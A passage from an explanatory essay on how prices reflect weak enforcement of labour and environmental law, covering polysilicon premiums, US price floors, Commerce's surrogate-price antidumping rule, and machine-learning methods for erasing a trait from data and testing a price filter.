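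Adding the markup to the Chinese price gives the right design, but the optimizer would still order the silicon from China, at an adjusted price of $12.06, compared with $19.14 for silicon made elsewhere. Adding the January gap leaves Chinese silicon $2.77 cheaper. Only adding the current gap removes the preference for Chinese silicon, because it makes the two prices equal, which the buyer could also do by entering $19.14 for both.

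### What the premium measures

A manufacturer pays the premium to avoid losing money at the border. If customs officers detain a shipment with probability q, detention costs L per watt, and a watt takes g kilograms of silicon, then a buyer who cares only about expected cost will pay at most

qL / g

extra per kilogram for silicon that carries no such risk. Suppose detention costs 10 cents per watt in storage, delay and resale elsewhere. At a probability of 15%, documented silicon is worth a premium of $7.14. If the customs agency loses staff and the probability falls to 5%, the premium falls to $2.38, although nothing has changed for anyone in Xinjiang. For a module that will never go to the United States, the premium is zero, whoever mined the quartz.

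The premium is a market price for enforcement risk, much like the discount on sanctioned oil. It doesn't measure harm to workers or pay to remedy it. The money goes to polysilicon producers in countries such as Malaysia, Germany and the United States.

To correct the optimizer's choice, it can be enough to add the full price gap to the price of Chinese polysilicon, plus a small extra charge to break the tie. But a charge on all Chinese polysilicon also penalizes material made with Sichuan hydropower and silicon metal from outside Xinjiang, which may be cheap for good reasons. A buyer who wants to keep that option has to charge by traceability rather than by country. The adjusted prices would then separate documented from undocumented Chinese suppliers, and so indicate where the risk of forced labour is.

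The premium is a poor ingredient for signal removal because it depends on what buyers expect American officials to do. This link was loose in 2026, when OPIS's price outside China moved by only about a dollar between December and October, but it is stronger across goods. Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026) describes the addition of 43 companies to the forced-labour list on 3 August, in supply chains including aluminium, lithium, cotton, tomatoes and sugar. A buyer who added market premiums for documented origin to its price lists would probably have to raise them for several of these goods within weeks. A system with the July and September lists could then identify the goods that American officials had just connected with Xinjiang, even if none of the market prices in July had shown the connection.

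A system that inferred the state of the law in Xinjiang from these premiums could also make serious errors because, as with the Urals discount, a wide gap can be a sign of strict enforcement abroad. If the United States stopped enforcing its import law, the premium would disappear, and the system would wrongly infer that Xinjiang's labour laws had begun to work.

Entering one price of $19.14 for every source avoids this comparison but overstates the value of the resources in a kilogram by $6 to $9, even by Wacker's standards. In the example this only made wafers too thin, but it also adds about 1.6 cents per watt to the cost of silicon modules when an optimizer compares them with thin-film modules, which need no polysilicon. A single reference price of $11.50 would also avoid the comparison, with less distortion. No one outside China offers to sell at that price, however, so the buyer has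 to budget separately for the remaining $7.64.

### A price floor for every country

The United States has since created something close to a reference price by law. The White House's August proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives Into the United States* (2026), sets minimum prices of $21 per kilogram for polysilicon, $100 per kilogram for ingots and wafers, 22 cents per watt for cells and 38 cents per watt for modules. The minimums took effect on 4 December 2026. If an importer has the required sales documents, polysilicon that enters at $5 incurs a $16 tariff and polysilicon that enters at $19 incurs a $2 tariff, so both cost $21. Without the documents, each incurs a $21 tariff on top of its price, so the $14 difference between them remains.

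The Center on Global Energy Policy's *New US Tariffs on Solar Products Establish Price Floors* (2026) compares the $21 with a world average of $5.27. The 15% duty applies to ingots, wafers, cells and modules but not to raw polysilicon. Older country-specific duties remain, so total import costs still differ by origin.

An optimizer choosing modules for an American buyer will often find the same minimum price of 38 cents whether the silicon inside cost $4 or $19. The buyer's price then doesn't reflect the difference in silicon cost, but the foreign manufacturer still saves about 3 cents per watt by using ordinary Chinese polysilicon. Bernreuter notes that a price floor leaves the extra profit with the foreign supplier. The manufacturer's own optimizer will therefore still favour the cheaper silicon, and only the forced-labour law and the other rules on origin restrict its use.

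The price floor for wafers also changes designs. It applies by weight, so it comes to about 12 cents per watt for TOPCon and 15.2 cents for PERC. TOPCon's advantage is therefore 3.2 cents, three times what it saves at the price outside China. Cutting 0.2 grams from a wafer saves 2 cents, so an American cell maker's optimizer would choose thinner wafers even if many more of them broke.

Raising the price didn't create customers for American polysilicon. The United States has little capacity for making wafers, and Wacker lost its last two US polysilicon customers after the announcement (Stan, 2026, *Wacker weighs closing Tennessee polysilicon plant after Trump tariffs, Reuters reports*). Companies that promise to build factories in the United States can apply to import set amounts of polysilicon, wafers and cells without the new duties while they build. Such a company's price list would again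 show Chinese polysilicon at around $5, while a competitor's would show it at $21.

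## The US antidumping rule that discards prices from weakly regulated countries

The import price floors on polysilicon override every low price, whatever the reason. The US Commerce Department has a more selective procedure for estimating what a Chinese product ought to cost, which it uses to calculate import duties. It can reject an input's price because that price comes from a place with weak regulation, and use a price from somewhere else. A buyer could filter an optimizer's price list in much the same way.

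### How Commerce prices a Chinese product

An exporter dumps a product by selling it in the United States for less than its "normal value", which is usually the price in the exporter's home market. If the imports also harm an American industry, an antidumping duty makes up the difference. US law treats China as a nonmarket economy, so the Commerce Department normally doesn't use Chinese prices. It asks the Chinese producer how much of each input it uses, then takes the prices of those inputs from a market economy, called the surrogate country.

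The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Ningxia Guanghua Cherishmet Activated Carbon Co., Ltd. v. United States* (2026), an opinion about carbon used in filters, explains how this works. As far as possible, the surrogate should be about as economically developed as China and a significant producer of similar goods. Commerce normally takes all its prices from one country. It then adds overhead, general expenses and profit, based on the accounts of producers there. Roughly,

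normal value = (1 + m) · Σᵢ qᵢ·pᵢ

where qᵢ is the quantity of input i that the Chinese producer uses, pᵢ is its price in the surrogate country, and m is the markup for overhead, expenses and profit. The dumping margin is the normal value minus the price in the United States.

Here is a simplified calculation for a kilogram of activated carbon. The coal and coal tar prices are Malaysian values that Commerce used in the case, and the other figures are invented.

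| Input | Quantity | Surrogate price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 3 kg | $0.385 per kg | $1.155 |
| Coal tar | 0.1 kg | $1.67 per kg | $0.167 |
| Labour | 0.1 hours | $4.00 per hour | $0.400 |

The inputs cost $1.722, and a markup of 30% brings the normal value to $2.24. If the carbon sells for $1.50 in the United States, the margin is $0.74 per kilogram. If Commerce rejects the wage of $4.00 and uses $6.00 from another country, the normal value rises to $2.50 and the margin to $1.00. This gives American producers who want higher duties a good reason to look for evidence that a surrogate country's prices are too low, and Chinese exporters a good reason to dispute that evidence.

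The method replaces prices but keeps the Chinese producer's own quantities. If a Chinese plant illegally discharges its wastewater, it uses no treatment chemicals or labor, so treatment adds nothing to the normal value. The surrogate producers' overheads may include some spending on pollution control, but this would account for the missing treatment only very indirectly. The factory in Lax that plated brackets could have all its inputs valued at Strict's prices and still appear cheaper.

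### The power to reject a price

The rule is paragraph (d) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculation of normal value of merchandise from nonmarket economy countries*, as Commerce amended it in 2024. Commerce could already disregard subsidized prices and prices subject to an antidumping order. It may now also disregard a price from a facility, company, industry, region or country where the protection of property, human rights, labour or the environment is weak, ineffective or nonexistent. Three conditions apply:

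- The price is for labour or a significant input.
- It comes from one country, or is an average over a limited number of countries.
- The evidence submitted in the case supports the claim that weak protection makes the price unsuitable.

If no comparable country has a suitable price for an input, Commerce may use a price from a country that is at a different level of development or isn't a significant producer.

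When Commerce proposed the rule in 2023, it argued that firms avoid a "cost of compliance" that their competitors elsewhere have to pay when their government doesn't enforce its protections (quoted in the blog post *New U.S. AD/CVD Regulations Will Take Into Account Weak Property, IP*). Its examples include factories that dump toxic waste into the local water supply, use forced labour, or use a patented process without paying for it.

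This is the avoided compliance cost, (1 − e)k in the price model. Commerce mentions the harm to society but doesn't try to estimate its value. The rule also covers more than the enforcement gap, because it applies in places that have no law to enforce.

In its final rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) says that a price can be distorted without being "aberrational", its term for an outlier so high or low that it may not look like a market price. This distinction is sensible. In the price model, source B's price of €85 would look ordinary in a list of prices between €80 and €110, so a test for outliers would accept it. Rejecting it requires evidence about how B's producers operate.

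Rejecting a price requires less information than correcting it, because Commerce only has to decide whether the price is suitable, while a top-up needs estimates of e and k. Other parts of the same package allow corrections. Where Commerce works from a producer's own reported costs, it may adjust them for weak enforcement by any reasonable method, even if it can't measure the distortion precisely. It may also treat an uncollected fine, such as one for pollution, as a subsidy equal to the unpaid amount. That is an unusually exact measure of non-enforcement, but it works only if somebody imposed a fine. Commerce declined to treat weak protection in general as a subsidy.

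### Whether Commerce is fit to judge

Commenters objected strongly to the proposal. One accused Commerce of acting as "judge, jury and executioner" on rights and environmental protection in other countries, subjects on which it had no particular expertise. Others complained that the rule didn't define "weak" or specify whose standards would apply. Another feared that foreign governments would copy the idea and penalize American exporters for poor enforcement of labour rights in the United States.

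The U.S. Department of Commerce replied that it has decades of experience deciding whether costs are distorted, and that this is the only question it has to answer. It would not judge whether a country complied with international law. Governments remain free to set their own priorities, but Commerce can reject prices that those priorities have distorted.

That answers only part of the objection. To find that weak protection has lowered a price, Commerce has to decide that the protection is weak, and skill in analysing costs doesn't help much with that. Its reply about standards is better. A country might have laws that meet every international standard but never enforce them in a particular industry. A fixed benchmark based on the text of the law would stop Commerce from considering what happens in the factories.

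Some critics worried that a government might hastily adopt protections after a complaint just to keep its prices in use, and they asked Commerce to disregard such "arbitrary" protections. Commerce refused to look into motives. If a government actually makes producers pay for a patent licence during the period under review, the cost is real even if the policy is temporary.

The rule lets Commerce discard prices from countries with weak protections, but Commerce refused to favour prices from countries with unusually strong ones, because this could introduce distortions of its own. It is looking for prices of inputs comparable to the Chinese producer's, not for the best environmental record.

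The legal objection relied on a World Trade Organization dispute over Argentine biodiesel, in which a panel found that dumping calculations are not meant to cover certain distortions caused by governments. Commerce answered that nothing in the WTO agreements obliges it to ignore such distortions. It added that rejecting a surrogate price can't punish the country the price came from, since that country doesn't pay the duty. This is true, but a Chinese carbon producer can face a higher duty because of conditions in Malaysian factories with which it has no connection. Commerce can defend this only if the replacement price is a better estimate of what the input would cost in a properly working market.

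### Malaysian coal and Turkish wages

In the activated-carbon case, which covered imports from April 2022 to March 2023, Commerce listed six possible surrogate countries: Romania, Panama, Costa Rica, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Türkiye. It chose Malaysia, the only one that exported more activated carbon than it imported, and used Malaysian import data to replace the prices of materials such as coal, coal tar and hydrochloric acid.

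Commerce made an exception for labour. There was evidence that forced labour was widespread in Malaysia's electrical and electronics industry, which employs a large share of the country's manufacturing workers. Commerce concluded that the average Malaysian manufacturing wage was "not the best available information" and used International Labour Organization (ILO) figures for Türkiye instead. It preferred Türkiye to Romania because Türkiye exported more comparable goods. According to the U.S. Court of International Trade's description of the decision, enforcement of labour law in Türkiye was not a reason for that preference.

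The court also doesn't mention any estimate of how much forced labour had lowered the average Malaysian manufacturing wage. The effect could be very small. Verité's *Forced Labor in the Production of Electronic Goods in Malaysia* drew on interviews with over 500 workers and found that nearly one in three foreign workers in the industry were in forced labour. If electronics employed 20% of Malaysian manufacturing workers, 30% of those were foreign, and a third of the foreign workers were in forced labour at wages 40% below everyone else's, the average manufacturing wage would be about 0.8% too low. Only the one-third figure is based on Verité's finding.

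The true effect could be larger if forced labour also lowers the pay of workers who compete with it. But Verité describes workers trapped by debts from excessive recruitment fees. A factory might record a normal wage for a worker who has to use much of it to repay such a debt, and the wage statistics would show no distortion. Replacing the Malaysian average with the Turkish one also brings in every other difference between the two labour markets, so the correction could easily be much larger than the error in the price. There may still be good reasons to refuse to base a calculation on forced labour.

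This was probably not the first use of the 2024 rule, even though the rule took effect on 24 April 2024, two days before the date of Commerce's preliminary decision. The court doesn't mention the new paragraph in its account of the labour decision, and the phrase "best available information" comes from the older statute. Akin Gump's *Proposed Regulations May Significantly Expand Commerce's Enforcement Ability of Trade Remedy Laws* (2023) reports that Commerce had already refused Malaysian labour costs, for the same reason, in an earlier proceeding on activated carbon.

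The final rule cites disputes from 2017 in which evidence of forced labour had already affected the choice of wage data. In a 2017 opinion, the U.S. Court of International Trade describes how Commerce had priced labour with official wage data from Bangladesh because the ILO had none for that country. The decision on Malaysian wages is therefore best understood as part of a practice that Commerce wrote into its regulations in 2024. That decision doesn't show how the court would treat one that relied on the new paragraph.

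On 29 July 2026 the court sent the choice of Malaysia back to Commerce. It found that Commerce had been unreasonable to treat Romania's failure to be a net exporter as close to disqualifying, since a country can produce a good deal and use most of it at home. Romania had exported 35 to 52 tonnes of activated carbon, depending on the source and period. Forced labour was not the reason for the court's decision, but the labour finding mattered indirectly. Commerce had considered Malaysia's data more complete than Romania's, and the court pointed out that Malaysia had no usable labour data either.

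The court also told Commerce to reconsider its use of the Malaysian price of hydrochloric acid. That price had risen 130% since the previous review, and the exporters said it was 500% above the next highest price among the listed countries. Commerce had compared it only with earlier Malaysian prices and called it "only 79 percent" higher than the price two reviews before. In the same case, then, Commerce rejected a wage as distorted without claiming it was an outlier, but accepted an acid price that looked very much like one.

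### Two units of coal tar from Costa Rica

The Chinese producers use coal tar, a by-product of coal, to make activated carbon. One exporter submitted these import figures for four of the listed countries. The units are unspecified, and the calculations below assume they are the same for every country.

| Country | Quantity imported | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 1,261,200 | $0.34 |
| Türkiye | 212,350 | $1.55 |
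| Malaysia | 173,802 | $1.65 |
| Costa Rica | 2 | $53.54 |

The highest of the four prices is 157 times the lowest. Their simple average is $14.27, their median is $1.60, and their average weighted by quantity is $0.63. Commerce's own figures were $1.67 per kilogram for Malaysia, $1.48 for Türkiye and $21.48 for Costa Rica. Those figures come from a database that excludes imports from nonmarket economies and from countries with general export subsidies.

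The court accepted the Malaysian price partly because it fell "squarely within the range" of the other countries' prices. But that range extends to $53.54 because of a two-unit shipment to Costa Rica, so almost any price would fall within it. The closeness of the Turkish price is a much better argument for accepting the Malaysian one. Commerce also noted that the Malaysian price was in line with earlier reviews. According to the government, it was nearly identical to the 2017–2018 value and 38% above the average of the last five reviews.

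Differences like these would hide an enforcement gap of ordinary size. If weak enforcement had lowered the Malaysian price by 15%, as it did for source B in the price model, the fully compliant price would be $1.94, which is $0.29 higher. The Malaysian and Romanian prices differ by $1.31. Some inputs vary less between countries, such as sub-bituminous coal, which was about $390 a tonne in Malaysia and about $310 in Romania.

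The country names are also misleading, because these are import prices. Malaysia's coal tar came from Spain, Australia and Taiwan, and Romania's came only from Ukraine. A low price in the row for Romania could reflect poor enforcement in Ukraine, the effects of the war there, or a cheaper grade of tar, so it is weak evidence of how Romania enforces its own laws. Among the main inputs in this case, only labour clearly has a price from the country named beside it.

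Noise in the prices can even cause Commerce to replace a price that is too low with a lower one. If Commerce had found that Malaysia's coal tar price was too low because producers there ignored pollution rules, switching to Türkiye's price would have lowered it by 6%, and switching to Romania's would have lowered it by 79%. In the simplified calculation above, the Romanian price would have reduced the normal value of a kilogram of carbon by 17 cents, two thirds of what the higher wage added.

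### Replacing prices in an optimizer's list

A buyer could apply the same rule to an optimizer's input prices. When there is good evidence that a supplier's price depends on weak enforcement, the buyer replaces it with the price of a supplier with no such evidence against it. Source B would then be entered at €100 instead of €85 and lose its price advantage. Unlike a reference price, this rule preserves legitimate price differences among the other suppliers, so source C, whose ore is easy to mine, stays at €90.

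The rule discards a price only when there is evidence against the source. Suppose two more sources that nobody has investigated, D and E, have e = 0.5 and e = 0.8, so they charge €90 and €96. Once B's price is discarded, D ties with C as the cheapest. If C sells out, the optimizer buys from D, which does only half of what the law requires. An optimizer will keep finding the worst undocumented source, much as it finds the largest error in a set of top-ups.

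Gathering the evidence is slow. The U.S. Department of Commerce requires the party that alleges a distortion to submit enough information to make the claim reasonable, and a bare allegation fails even if the party has no better evidence. The blog post on the final rule predicted that evaluating such protections would be a challenge and that lawyers for American industry could "get creative" with the new options. Even ordinary choices of surrogate can take years. More than three years after the last of the carbon imports under review, the court gave Commerce another 90 days to reconsider. McLoone (2026), in *Trade Court Again Finds China Chlorine Duty Review Lacking*, reports that in April 2026 the court had ordered Commerce to try again to justify using Romania for a Chinese pool chemical. A buyer who updates prices every week would have to decide with much less evidence.

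Commerce keeps the work manageable by considering only labour and significant inputs. Suppose hydrochloric acid is 15% too cheap because its makers dump their waste, and it accounts for 2% of the cost of activated carbon. The error in the total cost is less than half a percent, and Commerce can reasonably ignore it because the Chinese factory's acid use is already fixed. A design optimizer is still choosing its inputs, so if an acid wash competes with a cleaner process, the 15% discount may be enough to make it choose the acid. An input that was minor when the buyer checked the prices then becomes a major one. The buyer would have to check again after each run, or limit how much of any unchecked input a design can use.

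The rule also misses some averages. It covers those drawn from "a limited number" of countries, which Commerce expects to mean no more than three. Commerce declined to extend it to larger averages in which a few countries account for much of the value. If four of ten equally weighted sources are like B and six are like A, the average is €94. That price keeps 40% of B's discount, and the rule wouldn't normally exclude it.

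### What the substitutions give away

Replacing prices removes the signal quite well if the optimizer sees one unlabelled price for each input. A table with coal at $385 a tonne and labour at $6.00 an hour contains no information about Malaysian labour law, because it has no Malaysian wage to compare with the Turkish one.

If a buyer filters prices this way but leaves the source labels in the table, the labels bring the signal back by showing where somebody found weak enforcement. In the carbon review, the prices for materials come from Malaysia and the price for labour comes from Türkiye. Anyone who knows that Commerce prefers to use a single country will wonder what was wrong with the Malaysian wage. Even if that wage was only 0.8% too low, a difference nobody could detect in the data, the Turkish label is obvious.

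A system that treated every substitution as a sign of weak regulation would make mistakes, though. If Commerce replaces the Malaysian price of hydrochloric acid after the court's decision, it will probably be because the price was too high. Arguments over single inputs are common. *CIT OKs Chinese Solar Glass Valuation On 4th Try* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the court approved Commerce's reconsideration of Romanian figures for one input in a review of Chinese solar cells that otherwise relied on Malaysian data. The type of input helps to separate the cases, since a replaced wage suggests a problem with labour law more strongly than a replaced price for glass or acid does.

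Removing the labels may not be enough, because Commerce prefers publicly available data. A system with access to the ILO's figures could match the wage to Türkiye, much as it could match a border charge on steel to India's default value. Rounding the prices would make such matches harder and hardly affect a design. Old tables would also show roughly when Commerce replaced the wage.

Commerce also has to publish its reasons. When it calculated overhead and profit, it left out the accounts of one Malaysian company, Greenlink, and the court sent that decision back because Commerce never explained it. The government's lawyers offered an explanation in court, but that was too late. A private buyer doesn't need to satisfy a judge, so it can keep its reasons in a file that the optimizer can't read. It still needs the file so that people can later tell whether a price was replaced because of forced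 labour or to favour a supplier.

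## Experiments on removing information from the data a model sees

A buyer can measure how much a filtered price list still reveals about enforcement. Machine-learning researchers have worked on a similar problem with personal data for more than a decade. They try to delete one trait, such as gender or race, from a dataset without damaging the rest, then train a second program to guess the trait from what is left. Several early methods seemed to work, but a better second program could still guess the trait.

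### Early methods, 2015 to 2023

Deleting the column that records a trait leaves information about it in other columns that correlate with it. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to repair those columns. The method ranks people within each group and gives everyone at the same rank the same value, whichever group they belong to. A woman who scored higher than 90% of women then has the same repaired score as a man who scored higher than 90% of men.

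Applied to prices, the repair would pair the cheapest plated part from Lax with the cheapest from Strict. If they cost €60 and €70, both prices would become €65. Prices would keep their order within each country, but the difference between the countries would disappear, including any part that comes from hydropower.

Repairing each column separately can leave clues in the correlations between columns. Suppose wages drive the prices of both bolts and plated parts in Strict, so a supplier that is expensive for one is expensive for the other. In Lax, the price of a plated part depends mostly on how much treatment the plant skips. After the repair, bolts and plated parts each have the same range of prices in both countries, but a program that compares the two prices for each supplier can still tell the countries apart.

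In adversarial training, a later method, an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, which a classifier uses for some main task. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the trait from the same numbers, and training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. The main task was to recognize sentiment, and the trait was the tweet writer's race, with dialect as a proxy. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

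After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the encoder had never processed. Adversarial training had removed some of the information, since a classifier reached 64.5% without adversarial training. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries removed more, but none removed all of it.

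Presumably the encoder had learned to hide the information only from the particular adversary it was trained against. A buyer who adjusts surcharges until his own test program fails could likewise end up with a filter that works only against that program, so he needs to test the final filter with newly trained programs.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, offered a mathematical guarantee instead, but only against linear predictors, which multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Such a predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when both groups have the same average representation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the data as little as possible. If the trait z is known for every item, and x is a single price, the formula reduces to

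x′ = x − [Cov(x, z) / Var(z)] · (z − z̄),

where z̄ is the average of z.

Let z be 1 for Lax and 0 for Strict, and suppose both countries have the same number of suppliers. All suppliers in Strict charge €100. In Lax, half comply and charge €100, while the other half skip €20 of treatment and charge €80. The ratio in the formula is −10, so LEACE subtracts €5 from every price in Strict and adds €5 to every price in Lax. Both countries now average €95, so no linear predictor can distinguish them. But every adjusted price in Strict is €95 and every adjusted price in Lax is €85 or €105, so a program that can learn "anything except €95 is Lax" will always be right. The optimizer will still buy from the plants that skip treatment, because their adjusted price of €85 is the lowest.

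### Equal on average, different within groups

Averages that are equal over a whole dataset can also differ within parts of it, and a careless test can miss this. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied hospitals that want to share representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, programs could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Testing across all patients would miss this, since a program that tried to detect the tube did worse than one that knew only the diagnosis.

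He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the diagnosis and the tube are associated. Any representation that hides the tube from linear predictors both overall and within each diagnosis must then also lose its linear signal about the diagnosis.

The practical problem arises with prices even without such an association. Suppose a buyer has prices for 100 plated parts and 100 bolts from each country. Plated parts are €15 cheaper in Lax, and bolts cost the same in both. The average gap is €7.50, so adding €7.50 to every price from Lax makes the averages equal. Plated parts from Lax are still €7.50 cheaper than those from Strict, so the optimizer keeps buying them. It stops buying bolts from Lax because they now cost €7.50 more than those from Strict, even though the enforcement gap never lowered their price.

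The obvious remedy is to correct plated parts and bolts separately. He and colleagues did the equivalent with a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, linear classifiers regained most of the diagnostic performance they had lost with standard LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to its level with standard LEACE.

### What nonlinear removal costs

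It is harder to remove a trait so thoroughly that nonlinear programs can't find it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared earlier methods on tweets and short biographies. In its two main sets of comparisons, the trait could still be predicted 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than by guessing after the best earlier method was applied.

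Their method, Obliviator, uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that can capture any form of dependence between the representation and the trait. With suitable settings, its true value is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator repeatedly changes the representation to reduce HSIC while trying to keep useful information. It brought the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers at predicting the trait close to chance, but it also reduced performance on the main task.

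Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that cost. Their encoder compresses each representation, and a decoder has to rebuild the original from the compressed version and the trait. Because the decoder receives the trait separately, the encoder has no need to keep it. Training minimizes

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(compressed version, trait),

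where λ sets how heavily a remaining link to the trait counts. Simai and colleagues tested this on biographies, trying to remove gender while keeping the person's profession, one of 28. These are their results for BERT, an older language model, with the figures after removal read from a chart:

| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | over 99% | 80.5% |
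| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. Nearly complete removal therefore lowered profession accuracy by about 6 points. In a separate run that reduced gender accuracy to 54.7%, profession accuracy fell by about 8 points.

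The theory behind the method assumes that the useful information is independent of the trait. This will often be false for prices. Countries with weak enforcement, for example, may also have low wages, which are a legitimate reason to buy there. Simai and colleagues simulated data with three useful quantities and tied one of them more and more closely to the trait. The method kept the trait hidden and preserved the other two quantities almost intact, but it gradually removed the third. A price filter built this way could preserve differences in freight costs but erase much of the wage advantage.

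There is also a ceiling on what any method can preserve. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives it as

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

which means that the information the filtered data Z retain about the original data X can't exceed what was still unknown about X once the trait A was known. Suppose a list contains eight equally likely prices, four of which occur only in Strict and four only in Lax. It takes 3 bits to identify a price, and one of them identifies the country. At most 2 bits can survive, enough to tell which of its country's four prices a part has.

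A filter can reach this limit by pairing each price in Strict with one in Lax and giving both the same new label. Feldman's repair pairs them in order of price, so the cheapest part in Strict shares a label with the cheapest in Lax. But any pairing reaches the limit, even one that matches the cheapest part in Strict with the most expensive in Lax. That filter would preserve all 2 bits, but they would be useless for minimizing cost. The buyer should therefore judge a filter by the designs it leads to rather than by how much information it preserves.

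How much accuracy is lost by removing information also depends on the sample. When Akbari and colleagues made one dialect account for 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones, removing race reduced sentiment accuracy more than it did with less skewed data. A buyer whose quotations are mostly for plated parts from Lax and bolts from Strict should expect a similar loss, and could reduce it by getting quotations for both products from both countries.

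### Facts that no single document contains

All these methods start from a table in which someone has marked the trait. Language models can infer a fact that never appears in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Each distance alone only places the city somewhere on a circle. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general finding as models learning a hidden concept from examples that were each insufficient to determine it. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

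Later experiments extend the result to other kinds of inference. Researchers trained models to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option, and in some cases the models then described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats this and the hidden-city result as examples of the same ability to infer a common pattern from many observations. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), researchers trained models to reason in writing before they answered, and the models could then combine facts that had appeared separately in training. On some tests, including syllogisms, they did about as well as a model that had the whole training set in its prompt. On questions that only reverse a stored fact, adding rewritten examples to the training data worked better than training the models to reason.

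In the worked example, a system found an enforcement gap by averaging prices in a table. These experiments suggest that a language model might find one in price lists scattered through its training data, even if no single list reveals it. Prices are much noisier than distances, though. Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a city, whereas detecting the €5 gap took dozens of quotations from each source.

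The model in Treutlein's experiment had also already learned where Paris was, so training only had to connect the code to that knowledge. Similarly, a model could connect "Supplier 17" to a country known for ignoring wastewater rules only if it had been trained on text about factory inspections.

### Filtering the training data

The closest experiment to domain-restricted AI is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in 2025. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the documents about dangerous biology that they had filtered out. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a classifier to examine those.

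The filtered models lacked the knowledge the researchers tested for, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore, as the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But the models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

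This is good evidence that developers can keep a model ignorant of a technical subject, but information about enforcement would be harder to filter out. A document filter can recognize an inspection report, but it would keep thousands of price lists, each of which looks as harmless as the distances to Paris. An optimizer also usually receives its prices at run time, as part of the problem, and the filtered models could still use information supplied that way. Filtering the training data could therefore remove the explanation for a price gap, but removing the gap itself would require filtering the prices.

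A 2026 paper in Nature describes subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's trait through unrelated data. For example, a model that names the owl as its favourite animal generates lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also comes to favour owls. The effect depends on both models having started from the same or nearly the same parameters, so the numbers seem to carry traces of the first model rather than facts about the world. Finding an enforcement gap in prices is a different mechanism, because the gap is a fact about the world that any sufficiently capable program could find, whatever parameters it started from.

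### A test for a price filter

A buyer could test a price filter much as these researchers tested theirs. Suppose he buys 200 inputs from 60 countries. He first saves exactly what the optimizer would receive, including supplier codes, dates and blanks for missing quotations.

Next he needs an index of enforcement in each country that doesn't rely on prices, such as how often inspectors visit plating plants and what share of violations leads to a fine. He can't use the adjuster's own estimates, because a predictor could recover them perfectly from the topped-up prices even if enforcement were the same in every country. For example, if every country really has e = 0.5 and k = €20, the market price is €90 everywhere. If the adjuster puts e at 0.6 in some countries and 0.4 in others, the topped-up prices are €98 and €102.

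A vague index can also be misleading. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) dispute the idea that AI can infer "everything from everything" and warn against "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly. For example, a general score for the rule of law might mostly reflect national income, so a program that predicted the score from prices might only have learned to recognize cheap labour.

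The buyer then trains predictors on, say, 48 countries and 160 inputs, tests them on the other 12 countries and 40 inputs, and repeats this until every country has been in the test group. If the same country were in both groups, a predictor could identify it from its freight charges and output the index value from the training data. That would also be a leak, but the buyer can test for it separately by training a program to identify the country. The predictors also get a short description of each input, such as "plated" or "machined", so they can apply what they have learned to new inputs.

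He shuffles the index values among the countries, retrains the predictors, and repeats this many times to find out what chance alone would produce. With 60 countries, the predicted and actual values need a correlation of about 0.25 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Having 12,000 prices doesn't lower this threshold much, because there are still only 60 index values.

Chance is not the only baseline. He and colleagues point out that the authorized information can itself reveal the trait, as a diagnosis does for a chest tube. If a share p₁ of quotations from weakly enforced countries is for plated parts, and a share p₀ of those from other countries, then a program that knows only whether a quotation is for a plated part can reach a ranking score of

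1/2 + |p₁ − p₀|/2.

The score is the probability of correctly ranking one quotation from each group, with ties counted as half. For shares of 80% and 30%, it is 0.75 even without any price data. The buyer should therefore compare countries separately for plated parts and for bolts. Elazar and Goldberg similarly trained and tested their attacking classifier on balanced data, so that it couldn't guess an author's race from the sentiment of the tweet.

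The same predictors should also be run on market prices, and on filtered prices to which the buyer has added a €5 gap. If they can't find the gap there, their failure on the unaltered filtered prices is only weak evidence that the filter works.

The test must measure the damage to designs as well. If C(x) is the cost of plan x with every source priced as if it complied fully, the loss is

[C(x_filtered) − C(x_best)] / C(x_best),

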